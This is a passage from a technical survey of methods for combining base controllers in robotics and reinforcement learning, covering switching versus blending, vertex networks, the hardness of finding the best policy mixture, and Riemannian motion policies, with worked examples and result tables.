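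Liberzon (2023), in *Commutation relations and stability of switched systems*, notes that it is easy to construct stable systems that become unstable when a controller switches between them. For linear systems, *Stability of Planar Switched Systems* points out that stability under arbitrary switching depends only on the convex hull of the matrices, the set of all their convex combinations. So if a blend is unstable, some switching pattern is unstable too, and avoiding averages does not protect a learner that is free to switch.

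For collisions, however, switching needs weaker assumptions than blending. It is enough for every base policy to keep the same set forward invariant. The dynamics need not be affine in the action, and the set need not be convex. The robot that can step safely to the north or south of an obstacle can switch between these actions, even though it must not average them.

### Vertex networks

The shared-barrier argument shows that the safe actions in each state can form a convex set. A learner could then choose from the whole set instead of only from mixtures of a few base policies. Zheng, Shi and colleagues designed a neural network that does this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Control-Affine Systems with Vertex Networks* (2020). They assume known dynamics that are affine in the action, and require the states and actions to stay within convex polytopes (flat-sided shapes such as polygons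 and boxes). The actions that lead to an allowed next state then also form a polytope, and every point in a polytope is a convex combination of its corners, or vertices.

At each step, the program calculates the corners P₁, …, P_N of the set of allowed actions. The network produces one number λᵢ for each corner, and a softmax function turns these numbers into weights:

wᵢ = e^(λᵢ)/(e^(λ₁) + … + e^(λ_N)).

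The weights are always positive and add up to one, so the action w₁P₁ + … + w_NP_N lies within the allowed set whatever numbers the network produces.

In an example from the paper, the state is a point in a square with sides of length 1, and each action is added to the state. The components of the action must lie between 0 and 1 and add up to at most 1.5. From the centre of the square, the allowed actions form a square with corners (0, 0), (0, 0.5), (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). If the network's outputs are 0, 0, 0 and 1, the first three corners each get a weight of about 0.175 and the last gets about 0.475, so the action is about (0.325, 0.325). The program recalculates the corners after every move.

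A runtime filter could instead replace each unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Zheng and colleagues argue that this requires solving an optimisation problem at every step and can favour actions on the edge of the safe set. Their network avoids the optimisation, but finding the corners of the safe set can take a lot of computation. A box in n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners, which is 4 for two motors but more than a million for 20. They used simple systems where they could work out the corners by hand, and left systems with many dimensions to future work.

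The experiments used three simulated tasks to compare the vertex network with an ordinary network that received a penalty for unsafe states. Both networks used the same learning algorithm.

| Task | Limit on the state | Vertex network | Ordinary network with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | Angle within 1 radian of upright | Stayed within the limit throughout training | Broke the limit early on, respected it after training |
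| Stopping a mass on a spring | Speed at most 1 | Reported as safe throughout training | Still broke the limit after training |
| Flying a hovercraft to a target | Tilt at most 0.25 or 0.01 radians | Never broke either limit | Still reached large tilt angles after training |

In the first two tasks, the vertex network also earned more reward early in training. The stricter tilt limit kept the hovercraft from reaching its target, because the craft has to tilt to move sideways.

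The network checks only the next state, so the guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. Even if that state is allowed, momentum may already have made a later violation unavoidable, as with the braking vehicle. When no allowed action exists, the program picks the possible action that brings the next state closest to the allowed set.

The spring task shows that this can happen. The mass starts at a random position between −2 and 2 with a speed of at most 1, and the controller can apply a force of at most 1. At position −2, the spring pulls the mass to the right with a force of 2. If the mass is already moving right at a speed of 1, it will reach a speed of about 1.41 even if the controller pushes left with full force. No controller can respect the speed limit from at least 5% of the starting states, so the reported safety throughout training cannot hold for every possible start. The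 guarantee would be complete if the designer chose the allowed states so that, from each one, some action always leads to another allowed state.

### A bandit that switches at every step

Gohari, Djeumou and colleagues (2020) made weaker assumptions in *Blending Controllers via Multi-Objective Bandits*. They wanted to combine a fast controller with a safer but slower one without knowing the robot's dynamics. They call this blending, but their algorithm switches between the two controllers.

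The algorithm treats the choice between controllers as a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and observes the result. Each result includes a reward for progress and a penalty for danger, such as being close to an obstacle. The algorithm makes an optimistic estimate of both for each controller. It then finds how far each controller falls short of the other on the measure where it trails most, and picks the one with the smaller shortfall. For example, if controller A scores 0 for progress and 1 for safety, and controller B scores 2 and 0, then A falls short by 2 and B by 1, so the algorithm picks B.

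Gohari and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the algorithm's average "Pareto regret" approaches zero with high probability. This regret counts only choices where the other controller would have been at least as good on both measures and better on one. If the fast controller always makes more progress and is always more dangerous, choosing it every time gives zero regret, so the theorem does not limit the number of collisions.

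They tested the algorithm on three simulated tasks from Safety Gym, a set of test environments for safe reinforcement learning. In one task a robot had to reach a goal, in another a robot had to push a box to a goal, and in the third a car had to press a button while avoiding moving boxes. Each data point was an average over 30 runs of 1,000 steps. In all three tasks, the combined controller's average reward and average cost lay between those of the two controllers it was built from, so it was safer than the fast one and made more progress than the safe one.

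These measurements come from three environments and don't prove that the cost will stay between the parents' costs elsewhere. Gohari and colleagues warn that careless switching can bring the robot to a state that the safe controller cannot handle and that the fast one never encountered in training. The safe controllers had no hard guarantee either, since their training only kept the average cost below a threshold. Tossing a coin to choose one parent for each whole run would have guaranteed an expected reward and cost between those of the parents, without any further learning. Switching at every step is justified only if it achieves a better trade-off between reward and cost than the coin toss, but Gohari and colleagues did not report this comparison.

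## 2018 to 2022: the cost of searching only among mixtures

Even if every mixture of the base policies is safe, restricting the learner to mixtures has two drawbacks. The best mixture may be worse than the best policy overall, as in the 1993 experiment, where the gap was 6%. The best mixture may also be hard to find, even with a perfect model of the robot.

### An action that no mixture contains

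A blend lies in the convex hull of the base policies' proposals, whatever the weights. For two proposals, the hull is the line segment between them.

Suppose a robot has to drive 8 metres in a straight line, from rest to a stop just in front of a wall. Its motors can accelerate and brake at 2 metres per second squared. Two verified base policies accelerate at this rate for as long as they can still stop in time, but one brakes at only 0.4 and the other at 0.5. A robot that accelerates at a and brakes at b needs at least

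√(2d(1/a + 1/b))

seconds to cover a distance d. With full braking, the trip takes √(16 × 1) = 4 seconds. With b = 0.5 it takes √(16 × 2.5) = 6.3 seconds, because the robot has to start braking much earlier. No blend brakes harder than 0.5, so every mixture needs at least 6.3 seconds, 58% more than necessary. Letting the weights depend on the state does not help, and neither does more training. The designer would have to add a base policy that brakes harder and prove that it is safe too.

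The loss from searching only among mixtures can also affect safety if something happens that the proofs did not cover. If a person steps out 2 metres in front of a robot moving at 2 metres per second, full braking stops the robot within 1 metre. If the robot brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared, it reaches the person at 1.4 metres per second.

### The further loss from fixed weights

Banijamali, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing over a Restricted Policy Class in MDPs*, studied the search for the best mixture in general. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model in reinforcement learning. It consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a cost or reward for each step. The base policies may choose actions at random, and π(a|x) is the probability of action a in state x. The policy class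 contains all policies of the form

π_w(a|x) = w₁π₁(a|x) + … + w_mπ_m(a|x),

where the weights are non-negative, sum to one and are the same in every state. At each time step, the controller draws one base policy with these probabilities, so it switches at random instead of blending.

An example in *Actor-Critic based Improper Reinforcement Learning* (Zaki, Mohan and colleagues, 2022) shows how much reward a system can lose by using fixed weights. The system earns a reward of 1 if it goes right in the first state and then up in the second, and nothing otherwise. In both states, policy 1 goes right with probability 1/4 and up with probability 3/4, and policy 2 does the reverse. The table adds the best state-dependent mixture, which uses policy 2 in the first state and policy 1 in the second.

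| | Goes right in the first state | Goes up in the second state | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 alone | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0.19 |
| Policy 2 alone | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0.19 |
| Best fixed mixture | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| Best state-dependent mixture | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0.56 |
| Best policy of any kind | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The best fixed mixture earns more than either base policy but less than half as much as the state-dependent one. From the second state onwards, it does worse than policy 1, earning 0.5 on average while policy 1 earns 0.75.

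### Why the best fixed mixture is hard to find

Banijamali and colleagues proved that finding the best fixed mixture is NP-hard. A fast algorithm for it would also quickly solve a large family of other problems for which nobody knows a fast algorithm.

Banijamali and colleagues start their proof from the independent set problem, which is NP-hard. An independent set is a group of points in a network with no line between any two of them, and the problem is to decide whether a network contains one of a given size. For a network of m points, they construct an MDP with m base policies, a start state, one state for each point, a state with cost 1 and a state with cost 0. From the start state, policy i moves to the state for point i. From the state for point k, policy i moves to the cost-1 state if points i and k are the same or joined by a line, and to the cost-0 state otherwise.

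A fixed mixture draws one policy at the start and draws again at the point it reaches. It incurs a penalty if the two policies are the same or neighbours. The probability of this is wᵀ(I + G)w, where w is the vector of mixture weights, I is the identity matrix, and G is a matrix with a 1 for each pair of neighbours and 0 elsewhere. By a theorem of Motzkin and Straus, the smallest possible value is 1 divided by the size of the largest independent set, which is the largest set of policies in which no two are neighbours.

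If three points are in a row, with lines from the middle one to both ends, putting all the weight on one point gives a probability of 1. Equal weights on all three give 7/9. Half the weight on each end gives 1/2, which is the minimum because the two ends are the largest independent set. Anyone who could always find the best weights quickly could therefore also quickly find the size of the largest independent set.

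*On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (2011) had already proved a closely related result, that finding the best "blind" controller is NP-hard. A blind controller uses the same action probabilities in every state, so it is a fixed mixture of policies that each always take one particular action.

Banijamali and colleagues also claimed in their preprint, *Optimizing over a Restricted Policy Class in Markov Decision Processes* (2018), that even approximating the best mixture is NP-hard, but they left this out of the published version. The claim follows from the proof if "approximating" means getting within a certain factor of the lowest cost. That cost is a constant divided by the size of the largest independent set, and estimating this size within a factor of two is also NP-hard.

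These results concern the worst case, with many base policies. With two policies, the designer has only one weight to choose and can try a thousand values.

### State-dependent weights as an ordinary decision problem

The proof works only if the weights are the same in every state. In the three-point network, a controller that can observe its state can follow policy 1 to the first point and then policy 3 to the free state, with zero cost.

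Zaki and colleagues point out that using a separate set of weights for each state turns the task into an ordinary MDP whose actions are the base policies. The reward for choosing a base policy is the expected reward of the action it takes. Every finite MDP of this kind has an optimal deterministic policy, so the best controller can select one base policy in each state rather than randomising among them. Linear programming finds this controller in time polynomial in the number of states and base policies, and the hardness result does not apply.

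If the robot blends the policies' actions, as in the 1993 experiment, it chooses a vector of weights in each state. This is still an ordinary decision process, but it has infinitely many actions, and the best choice may give weight to more than one policy.

An algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states can still be too slow for a robot. If four numbers describe the robot's position and velocity, and each can take 100 values, there are 100 million states, each with its own weights. A neural network like the one from 1993 avoids storing separate weights for every state, but then the robot is not guaranteed to find the best weights.

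### Combining occupancy measures

Banijamali and colleagues avoided the hard problem by combining the policies in a different way. The occupancy measure of a policy, μ(x, a), is the fraction of time that the system spends in state x taking action a, with later steps counting less:

μ(x, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(xₜ = x, aₜ = a).

The sum runs over all time steps t. The policy's cost, J, is the sum of μ(x, a) times the cost of state x, so J is linear in μ. J is not linear in the weights w, because changing the weights also changes which states the system visits.

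The method therefore forms a weighted sum of occupancy measures,

ξ = θ₁μ₁ + … + θ_mμ_m,

where the θᵢ sum to one but may be negative. To get a policy from ξ, it keeps the positive entries in each state and rescales them to sum to one. If a state has no positive entry, the policy chooses among all actions with equal probability.

If every θᵢ is non-negative, the new policy cannot beat the best base policy, because its cost is a weighted average of the base policies' costs, the same as choosing one of them at random before each run. Negative weights make improvement possible. Suppose two policies have costs of 10 and 12, and neither takes any action in any state more than twice as often as the other. With θ = (2, −1), every entry of 2μ₁ − μ₂ is non-negative. The new policy exaggerates the ways the better policy differs from the worse one, and its cost is 2 × 10 − 12 = 8.

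This example satisfies the paper's overlap condition with λ = 1. The condition requires each base policy's occupancy of every state and action to be at least λ/(1 + λ) times that of any other. Weighting the best base policy by 1 + λ and the worst by −λ then reduces the cost below the best policy's by λ times the difference between their costs.

Most robot controllers fail this condition because they are deterministic. If two deterministic policies choose different actions in a state they both visit, each takes an action there that the other never takes, so λ = 0. The Dirichlet and Neumann policies choose different actions almost everywhere.

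The algorithm has four steps:

1. Run the base policies, or use a model of the system, to find their occupancy measures and costs.
2. Draw a base policy at random, then a state and an action from its occupancy measure.
3. Adjust θ to lower the total θ₁J₁ + … + θ_mJ_m. If ξ is negative for the state and action drawn, also adjust θ to make it less negative.
4. Move θ back into the allowed range if necessary, repeat from step 2 for T rounds, and take the average θ.

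Steps 2 to 4 minimise a convex function, so they cannot get stuck in a local minimum. Their running time is polynomial in the number of base policies and proportional to the number of actions. Computing the occupancy measures takes time roughly linear in the number of states.

Let π* be the best fixed mixture and U(θ) the total size of the negative entries of ξ. With high probability, the cost of the resulting policy is at most

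J(π*) + Σθᵢ[J(πᵢ) − J(π*)] + (1/η + 9/(1 − γ))U(θ) + O(η)

for every allowed θ. Here η sets the accuracy, and halving it takes four times as many rounds.

Because the θᵢ sum to one, J(π*) cancels out of this apparent comparison with the best mixture, leaving only the base policies' own costs. A separate lemma links the result to the best mixture. It shows that if the base policies' state occupancies differ by at most ε in total, those of any mixture differ from theirs by at most ε(1 + γ)/(1 − γ), which is 19ε for γ = 0.9. The proof therefore ensures a result close to the best mixture mainly when the base policies are so similar that mixing them makes little difference.

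Banijamali and colleagues call the method safe because only the base policies run during the optimisation. Methods that improve a mixture step by step have to try intermediate mixtures, some of which may be unsafe. The final policy still needs its own safety proof, because negative weights can take it outside the convex hull. In most states, it takes only actions that at least one base policy might take there. But in states where ξ has no positive entry, the policy picks at random from all actions, which a robot near a wall should never do. A designer would have to use a base policy in those states instead.

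### Three queueing experiments

The experiments used simulated queues of jobs instead of robots. In the first, the controller chose how fast to serve a single queue, and the penalty rose with the queue's length and the speed of service. In the other two, servers chose which of several queues to serve, and the penalty was the number of jobs waiting.

| | Best base policy | Best fixed mixture found | Combined occupancy measures |
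|---|---|---|---|
| One queue, two base policies | 777 | 777 | 447 |
| Four queues, five base policies | 13.65 | 13.65 | 13.00 |
| Eight queues, three base policies | 21.78 | 19.14 | 20.59 |

In the first two systems, the best fixed mixture put all its weight on one base policy. For the single queue, Banijamali and colleagues also tried weights outside the permitted range. Weighting the worse policy by −5.49 and the better one by 6.49 lowered the cost to 534, so the ban on negative weights accounts for much of the loss in that system.

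With eight queues, nearly equal weights reduced the cost by 12%, compared with 5% for the occupancy method. But the occupancy method took less than a thousandth of the computing time, because the search for fixed weights simulated every candidate mixture for millions of steps. None of the three systems had unsafe states, so the experiments did not test safety.

### Learning fixed weights by gradient ascent

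Zaki and colleagues wanted to learn the weights without a model of the system. They call this "improper" reinforcement learning because the result can be a mixture of the given controllers rather than just one of them. Their first algorithm gives each of M controllers a score, turns the scores into fixed probabilities with a softmax function, and repeatedly changes the scores in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest.

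According to their main theorem, the gap between the current mixture and the best one after t updates is at most proportional to

Mγ²/(t c²(1 − γ)³).

Here c is the lowest probability assigned so far to any controller that the best mixture uses. The gap shrinks as 1/t if c stays above some positive number. Zaki and colleagues could not prove that c does so, but they conjectured that it does because c levelled off above zero in all their simulations.

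A small example shows that the theorem needs a further condition. Suppose one controller passes an obstacle on the left and the other on the right, and the robot draws a controller twice on the way. It earns 1 if the draws agree and 0 if they differ. With a weight of w on the left controller, the expected reward is w² + (1 − w)², so either controller alone earns 1. The algorithm starts with equal weights, which earn 1/2. The slope there is 2w − 2(1 − w) = 0, so the weights never change, even though c stays at 1/2 and the theorem requires the gap to shrink to zero.

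Random errors in the gradient would push the weights off this point, but they do not help with every trap. Suppose the left route is a shortcut that earns 1 only if the robot draws the left controller four times in a row. If it draws the right controller first, it takes a detour and earns 0.6. If it starts with the left controller and draws the right one later, it earns nothing. The expected reward is now w⁴ + 0.6(1 − w). At w = 1/2 the slope is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so the algorithm lowers w, the weight of the better controller, to zero and earns 0.6 instead of 1. As a result, c also falls to zero, contrary to the conjecture. Such traps are unsurprising, since finding the best fixed mixture is NP-hard.

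The theorem also assumes exact gradients. Zaki and colleagues' earlier version, *Improper Reinforcement Learning with Gradient-based Policy Optimization* (2021), describes convergence with estimated gradients as an open problem for general MDPs.

The second algorithm also learns to estimate future rewards. Its basic form is guaranteed only to approach a point where the slope is nearly zero, and it may get stuck there short of the best mixture. A more elaborate form approaches the best mixture up to an error that depends on how much each controller's advantage over the mixture varies from state to state. The error vanishes if these advantages are the same in every state, but then the weights would not need to vary with the state.

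### Mixtures that succeed where their parents fail

Two stable policies can have an unstable average, and Zaki and colleagues give examples in which mixing unstable policies produces a stable one. In one example, a server handles one data packet per time step, and a packet arrives in each of two queues with probability 0.49 per step. A controller that always serves the first queue lets the second grow by about 490 packets in 1,000 steps, and a controller that always serves the second lets the first grow at the same rate. Choosing between them by a fair coin toss at every step keeps both queues stable, because each is served half the time, slightly more often than packets arrive.

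The other example is balancing a pole on a cart. Zaki and colleagues took the gains of the best linear controller, added random errors to make one base controller, and subtracted the same errors to make another. Neither controller alone could stabilise the pole, but the algorithm found a mixture that could. With equal weights, the errors cancel on average.

The paper's stability condition requires at least one controller that shrinks the system's deviation at every step by itself, so it does not cover this case. The evidence comes from a simulation instead. A learner that starts with unstable controllers also has to run them while it learns, so a real pole could fall many times before it found the right weights.

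### Choosing a base policy in each state

Later research has mostly let the choice of policy depend on the state. *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* (2020) warns that a fixed mixture of base policies, which it calls oracles, can be "quite bad even if only one oracle is bad". It also gives an example in which switching between two equally poor policies is optimal.

A simple rule for switching is max-following, which *Active Policy Improvement from Multiple Black-box Oracles* (2023) uses as a baseline. The robot estimates the total reward it would earn by following each base policy from its current state, and it follows the policy with the highest estimate. If the estimates are exact, max-following is at least as good as every base policy from every state. *Oracle-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Max Value Ensembles* (2024) presents an algorithm that learns an approximate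 version of this rule. The number of value estimates it requests is proportional to the number of base policies times the number of steps in a run.

Max-following can miss a switch between policies that has to be planned ahead. Suppose that in state A, policy 1 leads to state B, while policy 2 earns 1 and stops. In B, policy 1 earns nothing and policy 2 earns 10. Policy 1 alone would earn nothing from A, so max-following chooses policy 2 there and earns 1. Following policy 1 to B and then switching to policy 2 would have earned 10.

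Mignacco, Jonckheere and Stoltz (2025), in *Online Matching via Reinforcement Learning*, aim for the best state-dependent mixture instead. For each state, their algorithm keeps a running total of how much better each base policy has been than the current mixture, and gives more weight to policies with higher totals. For K base policies, rewards between 0 and 1 per step and a suitable update rule, the average gap to the best mixture after T rounds is at most

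ε/(1 − γ) + √(T ln K)/((1 − γ)²T),

where ε is the systematic error in the estimates. With four base policies, γ = 0.9 and no such error, the bound falls below 1, a tenth of the highest possible total reward, after about 14,000 rounds. The result applies to systems with finitely many states, and the intended use is matching organ donors with recipients. A robot that used this algorithm would switch at random while it learned, so its base policies would all have to keep the same set forward invariant.

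Weights can also depend on only a few features of the state. In *Learning When to Switch* (2025), a maze robot uses Q-learning to decide when to change from exploring in a spiral to following a planned path, based on hand-designed measures of distance and of how much of the maze it has covered. This leaves far fewer values to learn, but the robot has to make the same choice in any two states with the same features, even if a different policy would be better in each.

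## 2019 to 2024: learned weights for robot motion policies

Weights that vary with the state can earn far more reward than fixed ones, but in the 1993 method they also removed the surface L that the arrival argument relied on. In 2019, robotics researchers showed how to vary learned weights with a robot's position while keeping the motion provably stable. Each of their base policies handles one subtask, such as bringing the hand to a target or keeping the elbow off a table. A reaching policy on its own may drive the arm into an obstacle, so safety has to come from combining the policies.

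### Riemannian motion policies

*Riemannian Motion Policies* (2018) describes each subtask by a desired acceleration, a, and a matrix, M, that specifies how much this acceleration matters in each direction. If all the policies use the same coordinates, the controller combines them by a matrix-weighted average:

a = (M₁ + … + Mₙ)⁻¹(M₁a₁ + … + Mₙaₙ).

For example, a robot might have a wall to its east and a target to its north-east. The reaching policy outputs accelerations of 1 east and 1 north, with a weight of 1 in both directions. The wall policy outputs 1 west, with a weight of 9 in the east–west direction and 0 in the north–south direction. The combined eastward acceleration is (1 × 1 − 9 × 1)/10 = −0.8. Only the reaching policy has weight in the north–south direction, so the northward acceleration is still 1. An ordinary average, with a single weight for each policy (0.1 for reaching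 and 0.9 for the wall), would give the same eastward acceleration but a northward acceleration of only 0.1.

This command is not a convex combination of the two proposals, so the earlier proof for policies that share a barrier inequality does not apply to it. If e and n are the eastward and northward accelerations, both proposals satisfy 2n − e ≤ 1, but the combined command has 2n − e = 2.8.

Designers usually write each policy in whichever coordinates are simplest. Avoiding an obstacle may require only one coordinate, the distance between the obstacle and a point on the arm. A matrix called the Jacobian, J, converts joint speeds into the rate at which this distance changes. The program uses the Jacobian to translate each policy into joint coordinates, where M becomes JᵀMJ, and then computes the average.

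### Weights that reshape the energy

RMPflow, a 2018 method for combining such policies, has a stability proof. Each base policy must make its part of the robot move like a mass on a damped spring, although the mass may vary with position and velocity. The policy then has an energy

Vᵢ = ½ẋᵀGᵢẋ + Φᵢ,

where the first term is kinetic energy, with Gᵢ in the role of the mass, and Φᵢ is a potential. Damping drains this energy, and under the combined policy the sum of all the energies never rises.

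The designer still has to choose good matrices, which is difficult. *Riemannian Motion Policy Fusion through Learnable Lyapunov Function Reshaping* (Mukadam, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) therefore adds a learned weight wᵢ to each policy. Its method, RMPfusion, lets the weights vary with the robot's position and uses V = w₁V₁ + … + wₙVₙ as the Lyapunov function.

Simply inserting varying weights into the average would cause the same problem as in 1993. The gradient of w₁Φ₁ + w₂Φ₂ is

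w₁∇Φ₁ + w₂∇Φ₂ + Φ₁∇w₁ + Φ₂∇w₂,

and the 1993 formula contains only the first two terms. RMPfusion includes the other two as well, along with similar corrections for the kinetic energy, so the robot moves on a true energy surface.

The theorem has two parts. A matrix is positive definite if it gives a positive value in every direction.

1. If the combined inertia matrix is positive definite, V changes at the rate −q̇ᵀBq̇, which is never positive. Here q̇ contains the joint velocities and B is the combined damping matrix.
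2. If the combined G and B are also positive definite, the robot approaches the set of states in which it is at rest and the combined potential is level.

Positive weights meet these conditions if the base policies' matrices depend on velocity in a suitable way and the weights themselves do not depend on it. A neural network that always outputs such weights therefore gives a stable policy before, during and after training.

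The theorem does not guarantee that the robot reaches its goal. With the corrections, the robot in the earlier example of an attracting stall point descends the surface

(1 − k)Φ_D + kΦ_N = 0.25x² + 0.05y²,

which is a bowl with its lowest point at the same stall point. The corrections rule out loops, because damping drains energy whenever the robot moves, but they do not rule out traps.

The theorem also does not guarantee that the robot avoids obstacles. In the 1993 method, the extra terms could push a robot into a wall. For example, suppose that at a wall Φ_D is 1 with a slope of 1, Φ_N is 0.5, and k is 0.5 and rises by 2 per metre towards the wall. The Dirichlet policy contributes a speed of 0.5 away from the wall, but the extra terms contribute (1 − 0.5) × 2 = 1 towards it.

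Collision avoidance follows only with further assumptions. The robot would need infinite energy to touch a stationary obstacle if the obstacle's potential rises to infinity at its surface, the weight on that potential stays above some positive minimum, and the other weighted potentials have a lower limit. Since V never rises, the robot then cannot touch the obstacle, as long as its motors can deliver the accelerations that the policy outputs. The same argument applies to joint limits, which RMPfusion also handles with separate policies. Mukadam and colleagues suggest designing the weights so that only the collision-avoidance policies are active when the robot is very close to an obstacle.

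### Learning the weights by imitation

The theorem allows any training method, including reinforcement learning. Mukadam and colleagues used imitation, in which a network learns to reproduce an expert's accelerations. Their expert was an RMPfusion policy whose fixed weights were hidden from the learner.

In the harder of two planar tasks, a simulated robot had to reach a goal past two obstacles. The training data came from 1,000 expert runs in 20 random environments. RMPfusion reached the goal in all 50 test runs in new environments. Two ordinary neural networks never reached it. The one with about as many adjustable parameters as RMPfusion collided in 28% of runs, and the other, 5.8 times as large, collided in 16%. The energy V fell steadily at every stage of RMPfusion's training, as the theorem predicts.

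Mukadam and colleagues then used a seven-joint Franka arm that had to reach around an obstacle. They trained the policy on 110 expert runs. Before training, the arm barely moved. After 300 updates it headed for the goal but often ran out of time, and after 1,200 its performance approached the expert's. The arm never collided in these tests.

The absence of collisions was observed in only 20 test runs per stage, and a policy that collides in 10% of runs would have a 12% chance of completing 20 without a collision. The comparison with ordinary networks is also biased towards RMPfusion, because the expert belonged to RMPfusion's policy class. A different expert might have required motions that no choice of weights could produce.

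### Multiplying probabilities

An average can still be a bad compromise when one subtask imposes a strict limit. *Composable Energy Policies for Reactive Motion Generation and Reinforcement Learning* (Urain, Li and colleagues, 2021) replaced each policy's single acceleration with a probability distribution over accelerations. The controller multiplies the distributions and picks the acceleration with the highest product.

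If every distribution is Gaussian, their product peaks at exactly the matrix-weighted average, and each matrix M is the inverse of a covariance matrix. A policy that tolerates little deviation has a narrow distribution and therefore a large weight. Distributions of other shapes give different results. Suppose that, near an obstacle, the avoidance policy gives zero probability to braking at less than 2 metres per second squared, while the reaching policy's Gaussian peaks at an acceleration of 1 towards the obstacle. An equal average brakes at only 0.5. The product is zero for any braking below 2, so the controller brakes at 2, the permitted value closest to the reaching policy's peak.

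To find the maximum, the program samples 10,000 accelerations, scores them in parallel on a graphics processor, and samples again near the best ones. Two rounds are enough, so the program can update the command at least 500 times a second.

Urain and colleagues compared three controllers on a seven-joint arm. The table shows how many of 100 runs reached the target in the three hardest environments. In the last column, the hand also had to arrive at a given orientation.

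| | Double cross | Cage I | Cage II | Cage II with orientation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential fields | 76 | 43 | 4 | 1 |
| Riemannian motion policies | 84 | 55 | 5 | 1 |
| Composable Energy Policies | 91 | 89 | 46 | 14 |

The only two collisions happened under potential fields in Cage II, so almost all the failed runs ended short of the target without a collision. For the hardest environments, Urain and colleagues recommend adding a planner that considers the whole route.

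Their theoretical analysis concerns how far the product of several policies, each optimal for one objective, differs from the best policy for all the objectives together. It does not prove that the robot avoids collisions. The braking rule applies to one instant at a time, and several obstacles close together may leave no permitted acceleration.

In a second experiment, a reinforcement learner had to make an arm hit a puck towards a target without touching the table. The learner supplied one more Gaussian, which the program multiplied with fixed policies for approaching a target and avoiding the table. This learner hit the table less often and earned more reward than one that started as a copy of the fixed policies and one that added a correction to their action.

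Some collisions remained, and they became more frequent when the learner could also adjust the width of its Gaussian. Urain and colleagues explain that a narrow Gaussian reduces the influence of the fixed policies. In an exact product, however, an action with zero probability under a fixed policy keeps zero probability whatever the Gaussian, so either the table policy did not exclude every dangerous action or the search did not find the exact maximum.

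### Planning the weights during the run

*Hierarchical Policy Blending as Inference for Reactive Robot Control* (Hansel, Urain and colleagues, 2022) keeps the Riemannian motion policies but adds a planner that repeatedly adjusts their weights to help keep the robot from getting stuck. The planner draws random sets of weights, simulates the blended policy with each set over a short horizon, and draws new sets near the best ones. Meanwhile, the blended policy continues to control the robot with the latest weights, so the robot can react to an obstacle before the planner has finished.

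In two simulated planar tasks, an added pair of policies pushes the robot sideways in opposite directions. With equal weights, the two cancel out, as the left and right policies did in the earlier deadlock example. The planner can steer the robot around the obstacle by giving one of them more weight.

One task had a goal inside a moving box, and the other had a maze of static and moving obstacles. The table gives results with moving obstacles for planners that used a 75-step horizon.

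| | Box: reached goal | Box: no collision | Maze: reached goal | Maze: no collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 0% | 100% | 77% | 89% |
| Planner chooses actions | 79% | 85% | 0% | 0% |
| Planner chooses weights | 100% | 100% | 86% | 87% |

With a horizon of 25 steps, the planner that chose actions directly did better in the maze but still succeeded in only 40% of runs. It reacted too slowly to the moving obstacles. Planning the weights improved the success rate in both tasks but did not reduce collisions in the maze. Hansel and colleagues attribute the similar collision rates to the underlying policies, which were the same in both cases.

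They also simulated a seven-joint arm with up to five obstacles in its way. The planner updated the weights ten times a second and looked 2.5 seconds ahead. The arm reached its target more often than with fixed weights, whether the obstacles moved or not.

Hansel and colleagues do not prove that their method is safe or stable, and RMPfusion's theorem does not apply because the planner changes the weights over time. Suppose two policies have energies of 10 and 1. With weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the weighted sum V is 1.9. If the planner swaps the weights, V jumps to 9.1 before the robot moves, and repeated jumps could cancel the effect of damping. The planner's weights are always positive and sum to one, but they have no fixed minimum, so the weight of an avoidance policy can become very small.

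### Geometric fabrics beneath a learned policy

A repulsive potential pushes on a robot even when it is standing still, so an arm reaching for a target close to a wall stops short of the target. Geometric fabrics reduce this error. *Geometric Fabrics for the Acceleration-based Design of Robotic Motion* (2020) defines them as Riemannian motion policies whose matrices come from a certain class of energy functions and whose acceleration grows with the square of the speed.

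The second restriction makes the path independent of the speed. A car that takes a bend twice as fast needs four times the sideways acceleration to stay on the same path, and a geometric policy increases its acceleration by the same factor. The policy produces no acceleration when the robot is at rest, so it bends a moving robot's path near a wall without pushing a stationary robot away from its target. A fabric also contains forcing terms, which can act at rest and pull the robot towards its goal.

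*Geometric Fabrics* (2021) tested this by moving an arm's target closer to a wall every five seconds. When the target was at least 10 centimetres from the wall, both ordinary Riemannian motion policies and fabrics came within a millimetre of it. The ordinary policies began to lose accuracy at about 9 centimetres and the fabrics at about 6. On average, the fabrics came about 50% closer to the wall. The experiment measures accuracy near a barrier but does not prove that the arm can never cross one.

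*Fabrics* (2023) presents the fabric as a stable layer beneath a learned policy. By default, the robot follows the fabric's paths, and the learned policy steers it from one path to another and regulates its energy. In *DextrAH-RGB* (2024), a system for grasping objects with a robot arm and hand, a reinforcement-learning policy outputs only 11 numbers: six for the palm's target position and orientation, and five for the posture of the fingers. The fabric turns these targets into joint motion, keeps the elbow out and the fingers curled by default, and pushes the robot away from collisions with itself and its surroundings. On a real robot, a proportional-derivative controller for each joint can follow this motion.

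This arrangement differs from learned weights because the designer fixes the fabric and the learner adds forces to it. The learner never commands the joints directly, but its targets can still pull against the fabric's repulsion. Stability follows from the fabric's mathematics, but the collision avoidance built into DextrAH-RGB is not guaranteed to always prevail.

### Reinforcement learning from a harmonic policy

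Rousseas, Bechlioulis and Kyriakopoulos (2024), in *Reactive optimal motion planning for a class of holonomic planar agents*, again used harmonic functions but did not restrict the learner to mixtures of them. The learner starts from a harmonic policy and can replace it almost everywhere except at the walls.

The robot is a point on a fully known map and can set its velocity directly. Its cost at each moment is α times the squared distance to the goal plus β times the squared speed. The algorithm is a form of policy iteration, which repeatedly evaluates a policy and then improves it:

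1. Simulate the current policy from many points along the walls, and record the remaining cost V at points on each path.
2. Estimate the gradient of V and train two small neural networks to represent its direction.
3. Use −∇V/(2β) as the new velocity away from the walls, and repeat until the gradient stops changing.

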